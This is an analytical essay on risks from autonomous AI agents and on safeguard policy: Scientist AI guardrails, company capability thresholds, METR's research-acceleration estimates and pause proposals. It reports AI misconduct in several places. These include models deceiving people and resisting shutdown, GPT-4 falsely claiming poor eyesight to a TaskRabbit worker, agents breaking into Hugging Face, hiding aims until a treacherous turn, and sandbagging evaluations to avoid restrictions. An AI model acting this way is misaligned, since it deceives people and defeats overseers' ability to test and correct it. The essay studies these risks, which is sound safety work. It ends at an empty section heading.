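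*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which models deceived people, appeared to act to preserve themselves or resisted shutdown. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) offers two explanations for self-preservation: staying in operation helps an agent achieve almost any goal, and self-preservation is a common theme in the human writing that models learn to imitate.

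These explanations make different predictions. Suppose an agent that has resisted shutdown learns that its operator will switch it off and that an identical copy will finish its job. It should now accept shutdown if it had resisted only to finish the job, but it might still resist if it had picked up the habit from human writing. Either kind of resistance could be dangerous, but only the first would support the general claim that Omohundro and Bostrom make. Developers might be able to remove the habit by changing the training text.

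**Failure to notice or correct.** An agent too weak to win a conflict with people would have a reason to hide its aims until it could win. Bostrom and others call the moment when it stops hiding them the "treacherous turn". Good test results would then be weak evidence of safety, and models often recognise when they are being tested. Oversight was slow in both the Hugging Face attack and the false tip to the Philadelphia police, but OpenAI and Anthropic did find out. Neither incident involved an agent that waited months before acting.

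**Irreversible harm.** No incident so far has come close to irreversible harm, so the case rests on analogy and expert opinion. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that deals between groups last when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict, and that people might lose this protection against systems that are more capable and can copy themselves. They compare such systems to invasive species, which can displace native ones without malice. They also cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from superintelligent AI above 10%. Those surveys are evidence that informed people are worried, but they don't measure the risk. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihood is very hard to determine, so they appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that people should evaluate a risk before taking it when the harm could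 be extreme and its likelihood is unknown.

### Risk from systems with no aims at all

Mitchell and colleagues reach a similar worry by a much shorter route. Their claim that risk rises with the control people cede holds whether or not the system has aims of its own. If a system takes N actions a day, makes a harmful mistake in a fraction e of them, and people catch a fraction c of those mistakes, the expected number that get through is

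N × e × (1 − c).

If a system takes 10,000 actions a day and makes one mistake per thousand, a reviewer who catches 90% of the mistakes lets one through each day. Without a reviewer, all ten get through. The formula does not take into account whether the system has a goal.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the point with a false alarm from 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. The computers weren't pursuing anything. An agent can also do harm because an outsider hijacks it with planted instructions, or because steps that each look safe combine badly. (Mitchell and colleagues compare this last danger to instrumental convergence, but their argument doesn't rely on it.)

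This argument has only three premises: people hand over control, systems make mistakes or obey the wrong people, and unchecked mistakes do more harm. There is good evidence for all three, but they support a weaker conclusion, that the risk of harm is higher, which does not necessarily mean a risk of catastrophe. For a catastrophe, somebody must also put the system in charge of something that can cause one, such as weapons.

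The remedy differs too. Mitchell and colleagues want semi-autonomous systems with clear boundaries and a reliable way for people to override them. That should work against ordinary mistakes, which don't depend on whether anyone is watching. It works less well against an agent that has a reason to avoid correction, because c will be lowest for the actions that matter most. Someone who accepts the five-premise argument will therefore want to remove the unintended goals or not build the agent, rather than rely on an off switch. Mitchell and colleagues, however, could still find a system without any goals unacceptable if it controlled missiles.

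Their claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is harder to accept. They themselves list gains in efficiency and assistance from greater autonomy, and an overnight coding agent is useful because nobody has to stay awake to approve its work. People also make mistakes, so removing a person from the loop could reduce harm if the machine's error rate is low enough. A person who approves everything without reading it adds very little safety, and users tend to stop approving each step as they gain experience.

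### Does competence imply a single lasting goal?

The five-premise argument is most worrying if capable agents tend to have one stable goal that they pursue indefinitely. Coherence arguments are meant to show that they will. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. A trader can swap the agent's apples for cherries, then the cherries for bananas, then the bananas for apples, charging $1 each time. The agent ends up with its original apples and $3 less. To be safe from such money pumps, the argument goes, an agent needs consistent preferences, and an agent whose preferences are consistent in the right ways behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Omohundro likewise expected advanced systems to approximate rational economic behaviour.

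The step from here to a dangerous goal has several problems. Bostrom notes that an agent with inconsistent beliefs has little to lose if it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker or refuses to bet. Removing every inconsistency also takes effort that the agent could use for something else. Elliott Thornley goes further in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), arguing that an agent can leave some options unranked and still avoid exploitation, as long as it never chooses something worse than an option it has already turned down.

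Even if an agent behaved with perfect consistency, we would learn little about what it wants. Rohin Shah showed in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a twitching robot perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of actions it takes and 0 to every other sequence. We therefore can't predict from consistency alone that a system will seek resources. We must also assume that it cares about something in the world that resources would help with.

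Defenders of the argument can say instead that an agent will fail a long job if it changes its goal halfway through, so training on long jobs should produce agents that stick to their goals. That seems right, but it supports only persistence within a job. A 40-hour time horizon is not evidence that anything carries over when the agent gets a different assignment.

Bostrom's argument also concerns what is possible more than what is likely. The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) observes that Bostrom supposes a superintelligent AI *could* have final goals that are stable and override everything else. One possible example is enough to defend the orthogonality thesis, but not to predict what developers will build. Bostrom also lists reasons for an agent to change its final goals, such as making its promises credible to others.

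Agents could still have lasting goals, because people may supply them. A company that tells an agent to "keep increasing revenue" and stores the instruction in a file has given it a goal with no end date. The agent's character doesn't need to be deeply consistent for that goal to persist, since the scaffold sends the instruction again with every request. For current systems, this seems a more likely source of long-running goals than a tendency of all intelligent systems to become coherent.

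### Many bounded services instead of one agent

If a lasting goal isn't a by-product of competence, developers may be able to get the competence without the goal. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler proposed doing this with a large collection of AI services instead of one general agent. Each service would have a bounded task, limited resources and a definite end. Together they could do anything a general agent could do, including developing better AI. In software, one service might write a repair, another test it, and a third look for security flaws. None would need the company's passwords or keep running once its part was done.

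Bengio and colleagues accept part of this in their 2025 paper. They suggest that narrow agents might be safe enough to operate if their knowledge and possible actions stay within one field, as with a system that only drives a car. But they warn that narrow systems could collude.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack also had separate, bounded tasks, which shows why that warning matters. Bounded tasks are not enough if the boundaries between the agents leak. The services may also be less independent than they look. If the same general model writes a repair and reviews it, it may miss the same flaws both times. Drexler's proposal is still a useful correction to the assumption that advanced AI must be a single agent, but dividing up the work doesn't by itself enforce the limits that safety depends on.

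### Can institutions keep control as adoption spreads?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute the premises about wide reach and failed correction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which can go only as fast as people and organisations change. Factories, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

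On this view, there is time to correct mistakes, and people have many ways to do so without first solving how to give AI the right goals. They can audit and monitor systems, give each one only the access it needs, and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing part of human work. They also doubt that anyone would give real power to a system that takes instructions absurdly literally, because it would have failed in less important jobs first.

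This is a good reply to the idea that a blundering paperclip maker could take over the world by surprise. It is a weaker reply to the idea of a treacherous turn, because a system that behaves well only while the stakes are low would still do those early jobs well. Doing them well is evidence of competence, but it is evidence of good intentions only if the system has no reason to behave differently later.

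Critics have also disputed the claim that adoption will be slow. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people are already adopting AI quickly, often without waiting for their institutions to approve it. Some of the most capable systems also operate inside AI companies before anyone else can adopt them, as did the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would have made no difference to that attack, because the model could act without any customer adopting it.

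Failures could slow the deployment of agents, as they have with driverless cars. Uber and Cruise gave up their robotaxi programmes after serious accidents. Chan and colleagues agree that failures discourage deployment, but they think hype and investment have a stronger effect. They point to companies that repeatedly deployed flawed systems, watched them fail and deployed more.

They also describe harms that might never trigger a correction. According to one investigation they cite, a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States. Each recommendation looked unimportant and no accident drew attention to the combined effect, so monitoring for alarming individual actions would have missed it. Institutions could respond to such harms, but only if somebody measures the combined effect.

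The normal-technology view therefore seems strongest for products that pass through cautious buyers and regulators, where failures are visible and people can undo the damage. It offers less reassurance about research systems inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues reject the idea that AI development follows a fixed course, and insist that calling a system an agent doesn't shift responsibility away from the people who build and deploy it.

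### A predictor that isn't meant to act

Another way to prevent the catastrophe is to build powerful systems without goals. Bengio and colleagues identify three "pillars" of agency: intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goal-directedness. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing one should prevent most of those dangers. Their proposed Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, removes the goals, and restricts the system's actions to answering questions with probabilities.

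LawZero, the research organisation where Bengio is scientific director, is developing the design. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes its central component, the Predictor. The Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, whereas a language model predicts the next words. For example, it receives the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and estimates a probability of 0.05.

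Developers would also prepare its training data differently, writing direct measurements, proved theorems and the results of computations as facts, and everything else as a record that somebody said it. For example, the Predictor would learn that a particular author wrote "AI will never surpass humans", and would have to estimate from the evidence whether the claim is true. This is meant to let it explain human writing without imitating the goals and deceptions in it. The 2026 paper sets out what this sorting of data must achieve but doesn't supply a finished method.

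The other main requirement, consequence-invariance, means that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game to be right. The Predictor would learn only from fixed data, so influencing events could not increase its reward. It could still forecast the effects of its own answers if someone asked.

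That ability makes it possible to use the Predictor as a guardrail. Suppose a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but before the software releases this answer, it asks how likely harm would be with and without the release. Bengio and colleagues compare the two on the log-odds scale:

excess risk = ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)),

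where p₁ is the probability of harm if the system answers and p₀ the probability if it doesn't. In LawZero's example, p₁ is 30%. If p₀ were 1%, the excess would be −0.85 − (−4.60) = 3.75. With a threshold of, say, 0.5, the system would refuse.

With this choice of scale, the system would allow larger absolute increases in risk in situations that are already dangerous, which designers would need to keep in mind. A threshold of 0.5 lets an answer raise the risk from 1% to about 1.6%, or from 30% to about 41%.

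### How strong is the safety case?

Bengio and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. It applies to harms that require many coordinated errors, such as underestimating the same danger again and again while keeping the other answers consistent. The probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most

C × R.

If all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a thousand. If C were a million, the limit would be 100%, so it would provide no assurance.

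Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because coordinated errors are rare among random ones, and that C is small because training has no signal that points towards harm. Both claims are plausible, but the safety case depends on how small R and C are, and nobody can yet measure them in a working system. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a hidden goal-seeking process could in principle develop inside the Predictor without appearing in its explanations, but they argue that it would have to maintain a coordinated pattern of errors, which training should penalise.

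LawZero acknowledges that the case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. These are large exceptions. For example, anyone with access could turn the Predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what someone pursuing a goal would do next, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the proposal as an architectural bet that deception and power-seeking will become less of a threat if developers put growing capability into explanation instead of open-ended action.

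### Economic pressure in favour of agents

A Predictor without goals could be very useful in science, where researchers often want to know which explanation is most likely and which experiment would settle the question. It is less attractive to a company that wants work done. Suppose the overnight coding agent produces 500 repairs. A Predictor could estimate the chance that each one is safe, but if a person had to install them at ten minutes each, the job would take about 83 hours. A rival company whose agent installs its own repairs would save nearly all of that time.

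Chan and colleagues identified this incentive in 2023. Bengio and colleagues largely accept the objection, agreeing that competition between companies and countries selects for more autonomous systems. They respond by combining the Predictor with an agent. In a software example from *AI Safety* (2026), a scaffold receives the goal and proposes installing a repair, the Predictor forecasts the consequences, and fixed rules decide whether to go ahead, ask a person or fall back on something safer. The company keeps most of the speed, and the goal is in ordinary code that people can inspect.

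This gives up part of the original advantage, because the combined system is an agent and the formal safety argument applies only to the Predictor inside it. LawZero is now working on agentic versions, which suggests that it takes the demand for agents seriously. According to the 2025 paper, the guardrail must also be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find plans whose dangers the guardrail can't detect. This requirement makes cost a serious problem. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the approach requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data. Critics reply that leading models are improving so quickly, and cost so much to match, that a safe alternative could arrive too late to matter.

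Even a guardrail that works as intended will sometimes block a profitable action, so companies under competitive pressure have a reason to loosen it or leave it out. Bengio and colleagues conclude that technical design can't solve this part of the problem, which requires coordination between countries. They hope governments will agree more easily on limits for dangerous agents if a safer kind of AI can already provide many of the benefits.

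## Setting capability thresholds for stopping development

Without an international agreement, AI companies have mostly written their own rules about when to stop. These rules rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability set in advance at which a developer must take a specified step. One of the first abilities that worried companies was a model's ability to copy itself, which outside testers had looked for in OpenAI's GPT-4 in early 2023.

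### From a test to a rule

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, test whether the model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown without help. The testers gave it a simple scaffold that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included setting up a language model on a new server and running a phishing attack on a specific person. In the best-known episode, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, so it messaged a worker on the site TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 reported that the model was ineffective at the combined task of copying itself, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, though the testers had worked with earlier versions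 than the one OpenAI released.

This test measured capability, not propensity. OpenAI had not announced what result would stop the release, so the test wasn't yet a rule. To make a rule, a company has to name the ability, choose a test, set the level that counts, state what must happen at that level, and say who decides whether a model has reached it. METR introduced policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with such a policy.

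Setting the level is harder than it looks, because a model can pass it between two tests. If an ability doubles every D months and tests are T months apart, a developer that wants to stop at level L has to act as soon as a test shows

alarm level = L × 2^(−T/D).

Suppose the limit is a time horizon of 40 hours, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and the developer tests every six months. The warning threshold has to be 12.6 hours, because the horizon could grow from there to 40 hours before the next test. If the horizon starts doubling every 1.8 months, the threshold falls to about 4 hours. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold safety buffer of this sort. The company dropped it in October 2024 because it didn't think the science of evaluation could support a precise figure. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six at that time.

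### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to delay development and release in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic must then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model or will soon have one can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

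Neither commitment applies if a close rival has weak safeguards, which is probably the most likely situation. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is weaker than it used to be. An earlier version let the company deploy or even store a model that had passed a capability threshold only if the required safeguards were in place, whatever its rivals were doing. Anthropic abandoned this rule in February 2026, arguing that if only careful developers pause, they lose their chance to do safety research and leave careless ones to set the pace.

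The argument has some force, since one company's pause might do little to lower total risk. But a pause could also influence rivals and governments. The new promise also depends on Anthropic's judgement of competitors whose work is largely secret, and a company that wants to continue will rarely find the evidence "clear" enough to make it stop.

Other parts of the policy have become stricter. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in the company's governance, has been able to demand an outside review of these reports.

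OpenAI's written commitment to halt development is firmer. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

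OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, had rules for stopping release and development, and it tracked "model autonomy" as a category. In 2025, OpenAI moved self-replication and resistance to shutdown into a new group of "research" categories, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports. OpenAI studies these categories but has no thresholds for them that require safeguards.

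The same update let OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly announce any adjustment. The same worry about rivals led Anthropic to rewrite its policy, but Anthropic made it part of the rule rather than treating it as an exception, as OpenAI does.

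Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* centres on Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. According to ConductAtlas, a site that summarises company policies, the main commitment is that a corporate governance body must approve a written argument that the risk is acceptably low before the general release of a model with a critical capability. This requirement can block a release, but it doesn't stop training. The first version, from May 2024, mentioned pausing development if safeguards weren't ready, but only as one option alongside more precise testing.

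In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its framework to cover large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. Internal use matters because a model can speed up research even if no one outside the company uses it. Here too, autonomy is no longer a separate domain. It was one in 2024, as AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* shows, but the April 2026 version combines machine-learning research and misalignment in one domain.

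### Why automated research became the central threshold

Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards for models that could replicate and adapt autonomously. In October 2024 the company changed this ability to a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing, because it had concluded that replication at the level it first considered didn't justify those safeguards. The same update added a threshold for the ability to do AI research.

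A model that can do AI research could undermine every other capability threshold. If it doubles the pace of progress, dangerous abilities in biology or hacking arrive sooner, and people have less time to test for them. The models may also be doing much of the research behind Anthropic's safety case, so the company wants its staff to consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence. Obedient agents that choose good experiments could be enough to create these problems, even if they have no goals of their own.

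Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if there is a "dramatic acceleration", in which the company observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The earlier rate is the fastest that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

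Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a 9-fold gain in total. At double the rate, the gain in one year is 9 × 9 = 81-fold. This is a much bigger change than doubling each researcher's output, which might speed up progress only a little if experiments still have to wait for computers.

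OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is higher than Anthropic's threshold. It requires either a "superhuman research-scientist" agent or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. At the ninefold annual gain in Anthropic's example baseline, five years of progress in one year would be a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. The two companies could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

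In July 2026, Anthropic also clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI only compensates for a slowdown. Suppose easy ideas run out and progress without AI would fall to half its old rate. AI tools that restored the old rate would double the pace compared with what it would have been, but they wouldn't trigger the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady overall rate could simply continue. That is reasonable, but it means AI could take over a large share of the research without the threshold being met.

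### How close current systems are

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so it is far from independent.

The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If all the work had to happen in sequence, and Claude did its 26% instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger, because Claude also speeds up work that people lead and makes possible experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. It could be smaller if Claude's share consists of work that wasn't delaying anything else.

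METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses how much AI R&D at the company has sped up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks on the study, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received a chance to try the models.

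Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was a composite of many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Brinsa notes that Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which makes the later increase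 look larger.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress about 1.7-fold. They now expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also finds the result significant but cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

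Whether an estimate of 1.9 counts as reaching a threshold of 2 depends on the burden of proof. If we treat METR's interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. A company that had to show it was safely below the threshold would already have to act, while one that acts only when its best estimate passes the threshold would carry on.

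Anthropic first told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended the prospectus on 10 November to say it had done so. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, said that this model had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because Anthropic based the November decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

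Anthropic says it has reached the threshold, but this doesn't oblige it to stop development. Reaching it calls for measures such as ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development that the company's models search for problems, and outside review of its risk reports. Anthropic must delay only in the two situations described above. One requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, which Anthropic could hardly claim with OpenAI and Google close behind. The other requires strong evidence that all its competitors have good safeguards.

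### How thresholds fail

In 2024, Anthropic tested autonomy with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Current agents can manage far longer tasks, so passing that test no longer distinguishes a useful assistant from an automated researcher. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out that a model had reached its research threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

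One subjective method is to ask staff how much AI helps them. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its case on automated research. It found that a survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In the informal polls from October, for example, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, while METR estimated that the company's pace had roughly doubled.

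Anthropic has responded to saturation by no longer relying on tests fixed in advance, which it thinks may miss new risks or signal danger too early. It now considers many kinds of evidence, including the overall rate of progress. This approach is less prone to saturation, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a score on a published test.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and if it knows that a high score will lead to restrictions, it could deliberately do badly. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. OpenAI made the hiding of capabilities one of its research categories, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* tracks models' stealth and situational awareness.

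These responses help detect the problem but don't solve it. A threshold based on the pace of research is probably harder to evade than one based on a single dangerous skill, because a model would have to deliberately underperform on many benchmarks and in its daily work to hide an acceleration in research.

Vague wording can make it impossible to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, critics asked why this didn't count as Critical under the company's cybersecurity threshold. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if it didn't, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked. Fortune also included another reading, that a model might have to find a more severe flaw, such as one that gives control over the core of an operating system. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High. In a statement contrasting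 its new results with those for earlier models, OpenAI also said that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities. With that wording, the company at least acknowledges uncertainty instead of waiting for proof.

The research threshold has the same weakness. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's framework gives no criterion for distinguishing a superhuman research scientist from a model that is superhuman at narrower tasks, and doesn't define the safeguards that would satisfy the Critical standard. The lack of defined safeguards weakens the promise to halt, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI defines them.

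Anthropic has been more specific, but it revised its threshold in April and July 2026. It replies that nobody can yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and that this particular threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". Its reasons for each revision are sensible, but when a company rewrites a threshold while approaching it, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the company has clarified the threshold or weakened it.

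The most serious weakness is that the developer decides whether it has crossed its own threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision and then inform the board and the trust. They need approval from both bodies only if the case for continuing relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, recommends which safeguards to require. According to the critique of OpenAI's red line, no outside evaluator assessed self-improvement for GPT-5.5, although outsiders did test the model's biological and hacking abilities. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April update, finds that Google DeepMind also relies on internal judgement.

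Some evidence suggests that this affects what the public learns. Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

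Readers can't fully check METR's conclusions either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, admitted that this made the work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. The second reason is hard to dismiss, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would defeat the purpose of the threshold. But it doesn't explain why a government or another trusted reviewer shouldn't see the evidence in private, as METR did.

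Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR access and leaving it in control of its own conclusions, which no rule required. Anthropic also acknowledges in its policy that self-assessment isn't the best arrangement, and recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a safety case and whether the case is good enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for writing such requirements into law.

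## Comparing the calls to pause development

Companies can move thresholds they set themselves, so many people have asked for limits that the companies don't control. News reports tend to call all of these demands a pause, though some would stop very little. The demands can be compared by what would trigger the limit, what would have to stop, who would enforce it and when it would end. For autonomous agents, it also matters how much of the case for each limit depends on autonomy and how much on general capability.

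### Six months in 2023

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The letter appeared about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. Developers and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules.

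Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described the limit as covering models "larger than GPT-4" rather than "more powerful". A smaller model can be more powerful than a larger one, and OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, so outsiders could not check whether another model was larger. There was also no agreed way to measure how powerful a model was.

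According to the FAQs, the pause would also not cover other AI research or products already on the market. It therefore would not have covered AutoGPT, which appeared at about the same time and made GPT-4 more autonomous without anyone training a new model. The letter was about AI with "human-competitive intelligence", and what it asked to stop depended little on autonomy.

No leading developer paused its work. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. In October, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but the order did not limit the size of those runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

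Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks what anyone would have done with the extra time, since the models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in significant ways. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

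This is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but the 2023 letter also called for time to develop rules and oversight, which didn't have to wait for better models. More than three years later, over a thousand employees of AI companies, including Amodei, wrote that the world still lacked the tools to control the pace of development. Six months might not have been enough to produce those tools, but there was useful work to do on them.

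### Limits on a kind of system

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, proposed in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that nobody should build systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Systems with only one or two of these properties could continue under safety rules. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins can be extremely capable without being general, and a driverless car can be autonomous but do little except drive.

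Autonomy is more central to this call than to any of the others. Like Mitchell and colleagues' case against fully autonomous agents, it is an objection to a type of system and has no fixed end date. The difficulty is that autonomy depends on the deployment as well as the model, so a customer could turn a developer's permitted system into a forbidden one by adding a scaffold and changing the settings.

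Aguirre's main enforcement method, limiting computing power, avoids this problem. Governments would cap computation at 10²⁷ operations for training a system and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it, until they agreed internationally to raise the caps. Stricter legal liability would also discourage developers from combining the three properties. Computing power is much easier to measure than autonomy, but it mostly tracks general capability. The caps would therefore also stop a very large system that only answered questions, such as a scaled-up version of LawZero's Predictor, even though the argument gives little reason to object to one.

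A fixed cap also weakens over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a baseline year, then after two years a training run of 10²⁷ operations achieves what would have taken 9 × 10²⁷ at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capability constant.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at essentially every cognitive task. The ban would last until there was strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories and described them as a bipartisan coalition.

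The statement has a clearer condition for ending its ban than the 2023 letter, which mainly specified how long its pause should last. But it doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how to recognise forbidden development before it succeeds. A developer training a somewhat better coding agent could deny that it was developing superintelligence, and no existing test would settle the question. The definition also doesn't mention autonomy, so the ban would cover even a superintelligent system that waited for permission before every action.

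### A request for tools in July 2026

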